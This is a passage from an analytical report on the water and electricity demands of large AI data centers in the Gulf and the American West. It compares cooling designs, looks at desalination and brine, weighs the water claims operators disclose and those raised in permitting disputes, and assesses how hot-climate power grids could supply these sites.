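| Highest in Zhang and colleagues' model | 2.63 | 23.0 million m³ | 63,000 m³ | 81 GWh (0.9%) |

The first row comes from Mobile Europe, a telecoms trade publication, which expects most UAE data centers to use dry or hybrid cooling and keep their WUE below 0.2. This is plausible for chips that accept 45°C coolant. If the air were too hot for dry coolers during a tenth of the year, and a spray then evaporated 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, the annual WUE would be 0.15. Zhang and colleagues found a lower median, 0.026, when sprays started only above 30°C, but that median covers every climate in the study. Abu Dhabi's WUE would be higher because temperatures there exceed 30°C for much of the year.

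Each of these rows needs three corrections. Data centers usually run at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which reduces 43,000 cubic meters a day to between 26,000 and 35,000. A site with cooling towers also takes in more water than it evaporates, and Microsoft discharged 38 percent of the water it withdrew across all its operations. The local utility also has to supply enough water for the peak day. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) puts the daily peak for data center cooling towers at about 2.2 times the average, or about 95,000 cubic meters in the example. The Gulf has a longer hot season than the United States, so its peak would probably be closer to its average.

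*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* also cites monthly WUE values above 9 in Arizona, six times the water needed to remove the computers' heat by evaporation. Lightly loaded buildings or heavy flushing could explain these values, and it would be a mistake to scale them up to a gigawatt data center.

### Spending electricity to save water

If dry cooling raised PUE by 0.15, the 1-gigawatt site would use an extra 1,300 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Desalinating the water for cooling towers would use 55 gigawatt-hours a year. On these numbers, a Gulf developer who cared only about electricity would build cooling towers and buy desalinated water.

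The desalination figure could be much higher without changing this result. Riyadh is about 600 meters above sea level, and lifting a cubic meter of water that far takes at least 1.6 kilowatt-hours before losses in the pumps and pipes. Older Gulf plants that boil seawater also use much more energy than membrane plants. Even at 10 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, supplying the example site would take 158 gigawatt-hours, about an eighth of the dry-cooling penalty.

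The 0.15 figure is much less certain. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* finds that evaporative cooling commonly cuts summer peak cooling power by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling. For evaporative cooling to save 0.15, dry cooling would have to use 43 to 60 percent as much power as the site's computers. An inefficient, air-cooled building in a hot country might come close to that, but a new AI site should not.

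In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, dry cooling gave a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in 76 percent of the combinations of climate and inlet temperature, because the evaporative tower's spray pumps run constantly while a dry cooler's fans can often turn slowly. PUE ranged from 1.071 to 1.191 with dry cooling and from 1.074 to 1.182 with evaporative cooling, so dry cooling could raise PUE by at most about 0.12 and often lowered it. Evaporative cooling kept its advantage over a wider range of temperatures in dry climates, so the Gulf will see less of this PUE benefit from dry cooling than most places. The simulation also assumed very efficient power equipment.

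The two options use the same electricity when

rise in PUE = WUE × desalination energy per cubic meter ÷ 1,000

At a WUE of 1.8 and 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, the break-even rise in PUE is only 0.006. If a site with 45°C coolant ran its chillers for a tenth of the year, and they added 0.10 to PUE while running, the annual rise would be 0.01. That is 88 gigawatt-hours, against 55 for desalination, a difference of about 0.4 percent of the computers' electricity. For such a site, the choice should rest on other considerations, and most of them favor dry cooling, because it needs no water supply and produces no brine. Its drawback is the power it needs on the hottest afternoons, 100 megawatts in this case.

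How much extra electricity it takes to save water depends mainly on the inlet temperature. It takes a lot for older chips that need cold water, but little for the newest ones.

A mixed design can get much of the benefit. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* describes a 24-month trial at NREL, a US government energy laboratory in Colorado, that paired the existing cooling with a thermosyphon cooler, a type of dry cooler that circulates refrigerant without a compressor. On-site WUE fell from 1.27 to 0.70 with no loss of energy performance. Colorado's cold winters suit dry cooling, so the saving in Abu Dhabi would be smaller.

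Developers will choose a cooling design by price, so a low fixed tariff for water or electricity could push them toward the wrong one. According to research covered in Middle East AI News' *GCC’s AI boom faces a water and energy reckoning*, cooling designs, fixed tariffs and multi-year utility contracts will become expensive to reverse within five years.

### Water used to generate the electricity

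Masanet's formula for the total adds the power stations' water, which WUE leaves out:

total water = IT electricity × WUE + IT electricity × PUE × power-station water per kWh

The last term ranges from zero to just under 5 liters consumed per kilowatt-hour for most types of power station. Withdrawals can exceed 200 liters per kilowatt-hour, because some stations pass a large volume of river or sea water through their condensers and return nearly all of it. Treating withdrawals as consumption can make a data center seem to consume dozens of times more water than it does.

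Dry cooling saves fresh water overall in the Gulf, even with the most pessimistic assumptions. Some critics argue that it only moves the water use to the power station. With the illustrative numbers, the extra 1,300 gigawatt-hours that dry cooling needs would have to come from stations consuming 12 liters per kilowatt-hour to cancel the saving on site. Only hydropower can consume that much, and the Gulf has no large rivers to dam. Even for hydropower, the figure is that high only if it includes all the evaporation from the reservoir, which brings one American estimate to 84 liters per kilowatt-hour.

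Even when a site uses little water, the power stations supplying it can consume more than the site does. At a WUE of 0.2, a PUE of 1.25 and 1 liter per kilowatt-hour from the grid, the 1-gigawatt site would consume 1.8 million cubic meters on site and 11 million at power stations. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) warns that using one national figure for each fuel introduces regional errors. This applies in the Gulf, where many coastal power stations cool with seawater and consume little fresh water. Solar and wind power need almost none, as The National's *Gulf pours billions into water security to boost AI and industry ambitions* (2026) notes. The actual total will depend on the mix of plants used by the site's electricity supplier.

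### Desalination, brine and treated sewage

Mobile Europe reports that the UAE desalinates more than 7 million cubic meters of water a day. The 1-gigawatt site would use 0.6 percent of that at a WUE of 1.8. The whole 5-gigawatt campus, if all of it were IT load, would use 3 percent on an average day and nearly 7 percent on a peak day. At a WUE of 0.2, the campus would use 0.3 percent on an average day. Saudi Arabia, which gets 70 percent of its drinking water from desalination, is the world's largest producer of desalinated water, so Humain's 3-gigawatt target for 2030 would need less than 2 percent of the kingdom's output even with cooling towers.

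These shares are small enough that the Gulf could supply the water, though a utility would have to plan new capacity for the larger sites. National totals understate the risk, because each site draws on only one or two plants and the pipes that connect them. A cooling tower without water stops cooling within hours unless the site has storage, so an oil spill, a breakdown or an attack on a desalination plant could shut down the computers. Storing three days of supply for the example would take about 130,000 cubic meters of tanks. In a long outage, the site would compete with households for drinking water.

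The amount of brine is proportional to the amount of fresh water produced. A membrane plant that turns 40 percent of its seawater into fresh water returns the other 60 percent to the sea with all the salt, about two-thirds saltier than it came in. The example site would result in about 65,000 cubic meters of brine a day. The fresh water removed in a year would equal a layer less than a tenth of a millimeter deep across the whole Persian Gulf, while evaporation removes well over a meter. Damage is more likely near the outfall, where dense, salty water can settle on the seabed and harm seagrass and coral. The risk from a particular site depends on which plant supplies it, how well that plant dilutes its discharge, and how much brine nearby plants already release.

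Some have suggested using a data center's waste heat to make fresh water. The National (2025) reported the idea of pairing new data centers with existing desalination plants, and Zhang and colleagues list desalination among the uses for waste heat. There is enough heat, since a gigawatt could evaporate roughly as much seawater as a cooling tower would evaporate fresh water to remove the same heat. But the coolant leaves the racks at a lower temperature than most thermal desalination plants are designed for, so a developer who proposes this should show a working design.

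Treated sewage is the more practical alternative. It contains far less salt than seawater and needs less energy to clean, and Microsoft already uses such sources on a large scale. Non-potable water made up 99 percent of the 423,000 cubic meters that Microsoft's data centers withdrew in hot, humid Singapore and 79 percent of the 420,000 cubic meters they withdrew in San Antonio, Texas. The supply is limited, however, because a Gulf city must desalinate water and use it before it becomes sewage. Gulf cities also irrigate parks and roadside trees with treated sewage. If a city has to irrigate with desalinated water instead because the treated sewage evaporates from a data center's cooling towers, the data center has not reduced the demand for desalinated water.

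Standard WUE counts treated sewage and drinking water the same. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, has proposed a version called WUE⁺ that distinguishes them. *Balancing Bits and Drops* gives the formula as standard WUE, times the region's water withdrawals divided by its renewable supply, times the share of the site's water that is potable. This gives strange results in the Gulf. The UAE withdraws about 15 times its renewable supply, so an all-potable site there with a WUE of 0.2 would score 3.0. An all-potable site with a WUE of 1.8 in a country that withdraws 18 percent of its renewable supply, the world average, would score 0.3. Desalinated water doesn't come out of the renewable supply, so the multiplier raises a Gulf site's score for groundwater it may not be using. A site running entirely on treated sewage would score zero, however much water it evaporated.

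### What the operators disclose

In Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*, Khazna's strategy chief said that operations "rely heavily on recycled water" and that PUE is around 1.5. In Fast Company Middle East, another executive described designs that favor treated sewage and adiabatic cooling, which evaporates water into the air to cool it. These statements suggest that Khazna's existing buildings evaporate a significant amount of water, but neither executive said how much.

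The PUE figures also need care. A profile in Intelligent CIO Middle East gave Khazna's PUE as 1.4. For a 1-gigawatt site, the difference between a PUE of 1.4 and 1.5 is 876 gigawatt-hours a year, 16 times the electricity needed to desalinate water for cooling towers. As Khazna's majority owner, G42 could publish the design PUE and WUE for Abu Dhabi together.

The National reported in 2026 that Gulf companies including Khazna and DataVolt, Humain's partner at Oxagon, have tested or deployed systems that can cut cooling water use by up to 90 percent. A 90 percent cut from a WUE of 1.8 would give 0.18, which agrees with the figure expected for the UAE. Operators get this saving only if they replace cooling towers with dry coolers, and "up to" doesn't specify how often that happens.

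Microsoft publishes more than most, but its figures are of little use for the Gulf. It reports a WUE of 0.03 for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which covers only data centers that it fully owns and that ran for the whole year. Its location list has 29 entries, none in the Gulf, and leaves out leased buildings and very small sites. The listed locations used 15.9 million of the company's 37.0 million megawatt-hours. The gap is wider for water. Microsoft withdrew 1.69 million cubic meters in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but the nine European locations on the list account for only 109,000. Offices, leased data centers and sites under commissioning could all be part of the rest. If Microsoft becomes the tenant of Khazna's building in Ajman, neither the WUE nor the list would include that building's water.

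Gaps like these are common. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a summary of a white paper on the twenty largest operators, found that seven publish no WUE. Some of the others report withdrawals, some report consumption, and some don't specify what they measure. They almost never separate out reclaimed water. Amazon's cloud division, which had the lowest WUE in the comparison, paid for the research, although the authors kept editorial control.

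A company average would not show how much water a single site will use. The useful disclosures are the site's type of outdoor cooling, the inlet temperature, the water taken in and discharged over a year, the peak-day demand, and the plant that supplies it. A UAE government report, *Crosscurrents*, could create some pressure to disclose these details. According to Water Technology's *UAE publishes AI water and energy report* (2026), *Crosscurrents* counts the water used in chip manufacturing and power generation as well as in data centers. It also urges the UN Water Conference, which opens in Abu Dhabi on December 8, to work toward a global declaration on responsible water use in AI.

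## Judging water claims in other dry regions

An inland data center without desalination plants like the Gulf's usually draws on a river, an aquifer or a city's water system, and other people already use most of that water. The developer has to obtain a right to it, the pipes have to carry enough on the hottest day, and the farms and households that share the supply may object.

### Water rights and spare capacity

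In much of the western United States, rights to river water rank by age, so in a drought the holders of the newest rights lose water first. The Central Arizona Project, a canal that brings Colorado River water to Phoenix and Tucson, has little water left to allocate. A spokeswoman for its operator told This Is Tucson that cities and industries already held all of its municipal-priority water. The project could still allocate about 45,000 acre-feet a year of lower-priority water (an acre-foot is 1,233 cubic meters), but a shortage would cut that off sooner.

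Developers therefore look for someone willing to sell, often a farm, but this doesn't always work. In *The Largest Data Center In California Has Been Denied Water For Cooling*, Fadilpasic (2026) reported that the developer was suing a public agency and hoped to combine the water rights of several plots of farmland.

A valid water right doesn't help if the local system can't deliver the water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* estimates that 100 megawatts of computers with evaporative cooling need 1,900 to 9,500 cubic meters of capacity on the peak day, and possibly more than 19,000 in a hot climate. The latest national survey of spare treatment capacity, from 2006, found an average of about 3,200 cubic meters a day in American systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people. A 100-megawatt data center, which is small by AI standards, could therefore use all of a town's spare capacity.

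### Cases from the American West

Only the Cheyenne figure in this table records water that data centers have actually used. The others are plans, permits or promises.

| Site | Water | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Blue, Tucson, Arizona (original plan, two sites) | 2.4 million m³ a year, mostly reclaimed | City's draft agreement | City refused, August 2025 |
| Project Blue (current plan, one site) | Up to 118,000 m³ of groundwater a year | State permits | Under construction |
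| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 30,000 m³ once, then 1,500 m³ a year | Developer's forecast | City water for the first fill |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 38,000 m³ once for cooling, about 28,000 m³ a year for offices | Company's forecast | Under construction |
| SpaceX, Cochise County, Arizona | No groundwater | Pledge reported by a county official | Undecided, November 2026 |
| All data centers in Cheyenne, Wyoming | 352,000 m³ in 2025 | Utility's sales | Running |

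Project Blue shows how much a developer's water needs can change. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, originally requested 1,910 acre-feet a year for two sites, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue* page. Most would have been reclaimed water, which in Tucson means treated sewage and cleaned-up groundwater, but the first phase would have used drinking water for up to two years. The second site would have used up to 1,040 acre-feet a year for up to 700 megawatts, according to Government Technology. That implies a WUE of about 0.2 at full load and about 0.3 at a typical load, close to the low-water designs expected in the UAE.

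Tucson's city council unanimously rejected Project Blue anyway on August 6, 2025, under intense public pressure (AZ Luminaria, 2025). The project would have been the water utility's largest customer, and secrecy had damaged its case. Officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, which the city manager admitted had left a "communication void". The county had agreed in June to sell the land, five weeks before the city's first public meeting on the project.

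Beale went ahead under county jurisdiction. Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025) reported that the company had wanted to join the city to get its water, and switched to closed-loop air cooling after the vote. Kunichoff's *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (2026) reported that the company that owns the project's wells now has state permits to pump 96 acre-feet of groundwater a year. The fair baseline is the 870 acre-feet once planned for this site, so the cut is almost 90 percent, but most of the 870 would have been reclaimed water, while the new supply comes from the aquifer.

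Air cooling also uses more electricity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* compares two Nevada data centers run by the same operator and finds that the mostly dry-cooled one had an annual PUE 6 to 10 percent higher. When developers say a site "needs" water, they usually mean air cooling would cost more.

Crusoe designed its eight Abilene buildings from the start with closed loops and air-cooled chillers. Builders seldom use this system at this scale because of its lifetime cost, according to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025). Each building takes a million gallons to fill and should need about 50,000 gallons a year after that. A 1-gigawatt site with cooling towers and a WUE of 1.8 would evaporate as much as the whole campus's yearly top-up in less than an hour. The Abilene figures are the developer's forecasts and cover only the cooling system.

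Texas is poorly placed to check data centers' water claims. Fewer than a third of the state's 341 data centers answered its voluntary survey on water and energy (Hunt, 2026, *Texas asked data centers to report their water use*). Companies also declined to appear at a legislative hearing in June 2026, and one lawmaker told Texas Public Radio (2026) that they "simply didn't want to face tough questions". The state's draft water plan relies on historical use and leaves out data centers (E&E News, *Texas water plan ignores data center surge*).

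Oracle's figures for Project Jupiter are similar to Crusoe's, except for an odd difference in top-ups. Each of the four buildings needs a 2.5-million-gallon fill, and Oracle expects top-ups of no more than 1,000 gallons a year. Crusoe expects at least 50 times as much for each building. Possibly Crusoe counts the water it drains for maintenance and sampling and Oracle doesn't. Kitchens and restrooms will use far more water than cooling, an average of 20,000 gallons a day with a promised maximum of 60,000.

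*Worries over water* (Burnett, 2026) reports that some residents doubt these assurances. The claim about the water's source most needs checking. Oracle is buying the water from an existing rights holder and says that total use, including its own, will stay below historic levels. If the rights holder now pumps much less than it once did, pumping could rise and still stay below those levels. Oracle is also paying to repair the holder's damaged wells, which could make an increase possible. Recent meter readings would show how much the holder pumps now.

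SpaceX proposes a 6-gigawatt site in Cochise County, Arizona. *Jobs vs. water* (Ramanjulu, 2026) reports that residents have raised concerns about water. *Cochise County Chair* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the chair of the county board said the company had promised to use no groundwater. The state's attorney general urged the county to delay a key land-use vote. At a WUE of 0.2 liters per kilowatt-hour, computers drawing 6 gigawatts would need 10.5 million cubic meters of water a year. The pledge gives little assurance until the company names another source or commits to dry cooling in a permit.

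### Counting data centers in dry places

Two statistics about American data centers are easy to confuse because both are about two-thirds. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that two-thirds of new data center construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress. According to Tom's Hardware's *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones*, the Guardian compared 809 planned data centers with federal drought records and found that 517, or 64 percent, were in places that had been in drought during the past year. Water stress is a long-run measure, while drought is a departure from local norms, so the Guardian's count can include a normally rainy county that had a dry year and miss a desert that had its usual rainfall.

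A third figure concerns a different risk. *Heat waves and drought imperil data center operations, report says* (Frank, 2026) describes an analysis by First Street, a climate-modeling group, that put 54 percent of the world's data centers in areas facing extreme heat or drought. First Street is concerned that power cuts and water restrictions could shut them down. A site can count toward the 54 percent because of heat alone.

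Such counts are a poor guide to how much water the sites will use. On a map, a dry-cooled campus like Abilene counts the same as one that evaporates thousands of times more water. Counts of planned sites also include many that will never be built. The Water Foundation reports that local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 projects worth $41 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The two-thirds figures need a baseline, because if two-thirds of new homes and factories were also going up in these areas, the figures would reflect where Americans build more than anything specific to data centers.

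Estimates of water volume are just as uncertain. Masanet reviewed 31 studies and applied their range of methods to an American example. The highest estimate was about 24 times the lowest.

### How water figures mislead

A data center's peak water use can be far higher than its annual average suggests. According to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, Microsoft asked for 700,000 gallons a day of peak capacity for a data center in Wisconsin that would use 23,000 gallons on an average day. That peak is about 30 times the average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for ordinary customers. Sites that evaporate water only on hot days have the best annual figures and the most extreme peaks, and in a dry region those peaks tend to come when demand from other users is also high. In another Wisconsin case, a request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to upgrades that cost the developer over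 $100 million. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* notes that this water was first reported to be for cooling and later said to be for fire suppression.

Data centers' share of water use looks smaller when measured by withdrawals than by consumption. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* projects that in 2030 they could account for 0.6 to 1.1 percent of withdrawals from American public water systems, but 4 to 7 percent of consumption. Data centers evaporate about 75 percent of the water they withdraw, while other customers consume about 12 percent and return the rest through the sewers, after which a town downstream may use it again.

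On-site figures leave out the water used by power stations, which is greater in total. The Water Foundation puts current direct consumption by data centers in the United States at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, and cites an estimate of 211 billion gallons for generating their electricity in 2023. Adding the two is also misleading for a local decision, because the power station may be in another river basin and its water is seldom fit to drink. Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes work by Guidi and Dominici, who treat the two as separate problems. A county that approves a dry-cooled site should know which power stations will supply it and where their water comes from.

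A "water positive" pledge promises to replace more water than the site consumes, and its value depends on where the replacement comes from. Tucson planned to charge Project Blue about $750 per acre-foot and spend the money on offsets. For the first phase's 440 acre-feet, the charge would have been about $330,000 a year, on an investment of $3.6 billion. The City of Tucson (2025) listed acceptable offsets. Treating polluted groundwater would have added usable water locally. Leasing Central Arizona Project water would have brought it from the Colorado River, which is also short of water. Buying storage credits would have transferred the right to water already stored underground. None of these would have helped meet demand on the hottest day unless the offset delivered water that day.

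Comparisons can make the same volume of water look large or small. Tucson's slides equated 440 acre-feet with the use of one average golf course or 1,760 houses. Both comparisons were accurate but covered only the first phase. At the same rates, the two finished sites would have used about as much water as four golf courses or 7,600 houses. The city also described 1,910 acre-feet as 6 percent of its reclaimed supply, but it was 14 to 17 percent of what the system delivers to customers. Some of the undelivered water supports habitat along the Santa Cruz River or refills the aquifer, and some flows out of the region.

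### Small shares of regional use

The strongest evidence that people worry too much about data centers' water use comes from Cheyenne, a dry city with a building boom. According to a city water official interviewed in *Do Data Centers Guzzle As Much Water As People Fear?* (Jackson, 2026), the utility sold about 3.5 billion gallons in 2025, of which 93 million went to data centers. He called this about 2 percent, though it is closer to 3. Data centers also used less water than their developers had first proposed, which he attributed to newer chips that tolerate higher temperatures. The projected share for Texas is also small, with data centers accounting for up to 2.7 percent of the state's water use by 2030 (Texas Tribune, 2025).

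This is a good answer to the claim that data centers will drain a whole state. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Google has committed to air-cooled, closed-loop systems for its new data centers, which strengthens the answer.

A small statewide share is a poor argument for approving a particular site, because the water comes from a specific town or aquifer. Margaret Cook, who studies data center water use at the research group HARC, told The Texas Tribune that a statewide share may look small, but a small community may be unable to handle a big jump in demand. A large site can also use a lot of water even if it is efficient. At a WUE of 0.2, the 6-gigawatt site in Cochise County would use about four-fifths as much water as Cheyenne sold to all its customers in 2025. In a basin where existing users hold all the rights, they would have to give up water to supply even a 2 percent share.

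### What a permitting authority should ask for

Beale redesigned its cooling only after the city refused it water, so an authority has the most influence before it approves a project. Horwitt and Raffensperger (2026), in *Protect Your Water from Data Centers and Large Industrial Projects*, provide a model ordinance for communities that want to write their own rules. The Texas survey suggests that reporting should be a condition of the permit, with a penalty for silence. The authority needs the same basic facts as for a Gulf site (the outdoor cooling equipment, the inlet temperature, the water taken in and discharged, and the peak-day demand). It should also ask for:

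- Monthly water figures instead of annual ones, for the first phase and for the finished site, with drinking water, reclaimed water and groundwater listed separately.
- The outdoor temperature assumed in the peak-day figure, and the utility's written confirmation that it has the capacity to spare.
- Any plan to add water sprays or cooling towers later.
- The water right itself: who holds it, its priority in a shortage, and how much the holder has pumped in each of the last ten years.
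- The power stations expected to supply the site, including any on the site, and how much water they consume and from which basin.
- For any offset, the project, the basin, the year the water will arrive, and evidence that the project would not have happened anyway.
- Publication of actual meter readings every month, and a cap that the utility can enforce by reducing supply. Tucson's draft caps would only have led to extra charges, which a developer spending billions can easily pay.

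## Supplying electricity in a very hot climate

A Gulf data center that saves water by using dry coolers needs extra electricity on the hottest afternoons, when demand for air conditioning is also highest. Annual averages don't show this peak, or how much a training cluster's power use swings from one second to the next. Those swings matter more on a small grid than on an American one.

### What the computers need from the grid

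Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, so the load is steady from hour to hour. It varies much more from second to second, because the chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results or save their progress. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, report that a site's power can fall to 20–25 percent of full power within seconds and recover as quickly. For a 1-gigawatt cluster running a single job, that would be a drop of about 750 megawatts. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) gives typical ramps of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second. Inference load follows users' daily activity and is less synchronized across chips, but the operator can't postpone a user's question until power is plentiful.

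Developers can smooth swings in power demand before they reach the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that runs dummy work on idle chips, so that each draws up to 800 watts. This eliminated the power pulses from training but wasted the electricity used for the dummy work. *EasyRider* (2026) instead proposes a new rack power supply. When the prototype's rack power fell by 80 percent, the draw from the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds.

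Backup equipment creates the opposite danger. When the grid voltage dips, batteries take over the load at once, and standby generators follow if the fault lasts. If many buildings do this together, power stations suddenly produce more electricity than the grid needs. Mughees and colleagues report that about 1,500 megawatts of data centers switched to backup after a fault on one power line in Northern Virginia in July 2024. A similar fault in July 2026 removed more than 3,000 megawatts of demand from the grid.

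Those data centers are connected to a grid that serves most of the eastern United States. Abu Dhabi, by contrast, has about 25 gigawatts of generating capacity, and its largest units are the four Barakah reactors, at 1.4 gigawatts each. If a 5-gigawatt campus switched to backup power all at once, the grid would lose as much load as about three and a half of those reactors produce. The connection agreement should therefore specify which voltage dips the site must ride through, how fast its load may change, and how it reconnects.

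### Heat raises demand and lowers supply

A gas turbine takes in a roughly fixed volume of air, and hot air is less dense, so the turbine takes in less air by mass and produces less power. The usual rule of thumb is that output falls by 0.5 to 0.9 percent for each degree above 15°C, the temperature at which manufacturers rate their turbines. By that rule, the loss at 45°C is 15 to 27 percent. Combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, tend to lose near 0.5 percent per degree.

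Cooling demand rises on the same afternoons. Suppose a site with 1 gigawatt of computers draws 1.1 gigawatts in mild weather and 1.2 gigawatts when its chillers run. At a loss of 0.7 percent per degree, turbines at 45°C deliver 79 percent of their rating:

- At 15°C, the site needs 1.1 gigawatts of rated turbines.
- At 45°C, it needs 1.2 ÷ 0.79 = 1.5 gigawatts, or 38 percent more, before any reserve for breakdowns.

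Gulf utilities often buy capacity measured at summer temperatures, in which case the contract figure already accounts for the output lost to heat. Deducting that loss again would understate a project's capacity.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts that electricity demand in the Middle East and North Africa will rise by 50 percent by 2035, mainly because of air conditioning and desalination, according to IIR's *Air-conditioning and desalination to drive half of peak electricity demand in MENA*. In the summer of 2020, when temperatures reached 50°C, the UAE exceeded its oil production quota because its power stations needed the gas that comes up with the oil, according to the trade journal MEES.

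### Gas plants and reactors

| Source | Size | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah reactors, UAE | About 5.6 GW | About $20 billion (2009 contract) | Running; fourth reactor since 2024 |
| Taweelah C gas plant, UAE | 2.6 GW | $2.1 billion or $3 billion | Financing complete, November 2026 |
| Al Dhafra gas plant, UAE | 1 GW | Part of a $9.8 billion program | Financing complete |
| Masdar solar and batteries, UAE | 1 GW constant | $6.1 billion | Under construction, due 2027 |
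| New gas plant, Saudi Arabia | 2.3 GW | Not given | Power contract signed, 2026 |
| Batteries, Saudi Arabia | 12 GWh | Not given | Out to tender, 2026 |

Gas supplied 71 percent of the UAE's electricity in 2024 and nuclear supplied 23 percent, out of a total of 169 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours), according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026). EWEC, the state company that buys Abu Dhabi's power, has forecast that the system will need 9.3 gigawatts of additional gas capacity by 2030, some of it from extending the life of old plants.

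A gas plant costs only a few percent as much as the computers it would run. Enerdata's *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close* (2026) puts the plant's cost at $2.1 billion, while MEED's *Gas-fired projects drive resilience in UAE power sector* (2026) gives $3 billion, perhaps because the two count different items. That is between $0.8 billion and $1.2 billion per gigawatt. Getting the turbines is harder than paying for the plant. According to Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026), manufacturers' order books are full for three years, so a plant without reserved turbines is unlikely to help a campus before about 2030.

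The four Barakah reactors could produce 44 terawatt-hours a year if they ran 90 percent of the time, almost exactly as much as a 5-gigawatt campus would use at full load. But Barakah's power already goes to homes and businesses. If the campus contracted for all of it, gas plants would have to supply those customers instead, and the country's emissions would rise by about as much as if the campus ran on gas. New reactors would add to the supply, but Barakah's four took about 12 years to build.

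### Solar power around the clock

Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, and EWEC are building the most ambitious alternative, a project with 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries that is meant to deliver a constant 1 gigawatt. We can check whether that can work with a daily energy balance, assuming that the panels can carry the load directly for ten hours and that the batteries lose 12 percent of the energy that passes through them.

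| Step | Energy per day |
|---|---|
| Demand: 1 GW for 24 hours | 24 GWh |
| Supplied directly by the panels: 10 hours | 10 GWh |
| Supplied by the batteries: 14 hours | 14 GWh |
| Solar energy needed to charge them: 14 ÷ 0.88 | 16 GWh |
| Total solar energy needed | 26 GWh |
| Solar energy available: 5.2 GW × 6 hours | 31 GWh |

The last row uses the equivalent of six hours of full output a day. Dubai's utility generated 10.10 terawatt-hours from 3.86 gigawatts of clean capacity in 2025, according to HiDubai Focus' *DEWA reports record financial and operational performance for 2025*. That is about 7.2 hours a day. Six is a safer assumption because the Masdar figure is for the panels' direct-current output, which is higher than what reaches the grid, and Dubai's utility may measure differently.

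So the project generates enough energy on an average day, with about a fifth to spare. The batteries also hold more than the 14 gigawatt-hours they need, which leaves room for wear. A short winter day with the equivalent of five hours of sun would provide exactly the 26 gigawatt-hours needed. If a dust storm halved the output, the project would fall short by about 10 gigawatt-hours, and another source would have to supply 1 gigawatt for ten hours. Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing* states that the Al Dhafra gas plant will support the solar project. The plant's capacity is also 1 gigawatt. The "round-the-clock" claim is sound for most of the year, and gas will cover the shortfalls on other days.

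Construction of Masdar's solar and battery project began in October 2025. *Masdar reaches financial close on ‘round-the-clock’ hybrid solar project* (Norman, 2026) reports that Masdar had completed the financing by July 2026, with $5.1 billion from 13 banks and $1 billion of its own money. The Chinese companies BYD and Sungrow are supplying the batteries, and Masdar expects the project to start operating in 2027. The Zawya announcement and Masdar's page both link the project to AI, but Norman found no formal contract to sell the power to a data center. Even if the Abu Dhabi campus took all of the project's 1 gigawatt, that would cover only a fifth of a 5-gigawatt load.

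If investors needed a return of 5 to 7 percent a year over 25 years, the solar project's capital alone would cost about 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Maintenance and replacement batteries would add to that. A combined-cycle plant costs far less to build but burns roughly 6,500 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour. Its fuel would cost 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour with gas at $4 per million Btu and 6.5 cents at $10, a price that imported liquefied natural gas (LNG) can easily reach. The solar project is therefore expensive compared with cheap domestic gas but competitive with gas at world prices.

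### How the AI load compares with official forecasts

| | Abu Dhabi campus, 5 GW | Humain's 2030 target, 3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year at full load | 44 TWh | 26 TWh |
| Share of national electricity | 26% of UAE generation in 2024 | 7.5% of Saudi grid sales in 2025 |
| Share of peak demand | 21% of the 2030 forecast for EWEC's system | 4% of the 2025 record |

The 26 percent share is close to the quarter of national demand that Zanon reported. Data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, which would make the share 16 to 21 percent. The table treats both headline figures as total load, so every number in it is too low if those figures refer to IT load.

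The 2030 peak forecast of 24.26 gigawatts dates from 2023, before the governments announced the campus. MEES reported then that EWEC expected its peak to grow by about 8 gigawatts from 2022. The full campus alone would need 5 gigawatts. EWEC has since raised its expectations, and MEED's *Abu Dhabi expects 45% emissions cut as electricity demand rises* (2026) reports a forecast that demand will grow by 70 percent between 2026 and 2033. Ibrahim's *AI, analytics power Abu Dhabi’s strategy for more efficient energy use* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi generates about 100 terawatt-hours a year, so 70 percent growth would add roughly 70 terawatt-hours. A campus running at full load would take more than 60 percent of that increase, leaving less for a growing population. Anyone judging the later phases would need to learn from EWEC how many gigawatts of the campus its forecast includes.

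The emirate has money for the expansion. An official told The National that capacity would grow from 25 to 50 gigawatts, with more than 300 billion dirhams (about $82 billion) going into power plants and networks "in the coming decades" (*Abu Dhabi's power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion*, 2026). Warner's *Tested by war, Abu Dhabi charts its energy and water future* (2026) gives almost the same sum for the power grid over a single decade. A 5-gigawatt campus that opened in the early 2030s would need the faster schedule. The UAE's energy minister called the growth in demand "overwhelming" (Argus, *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars*, 2025).

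The first 200 megawatts are a much smaller problem because they would use less than 1 percent of the emirate's capacity. The first full gigawatt also looks manageable, given the 3.6 gigawatts of new gas plants and the solar project.

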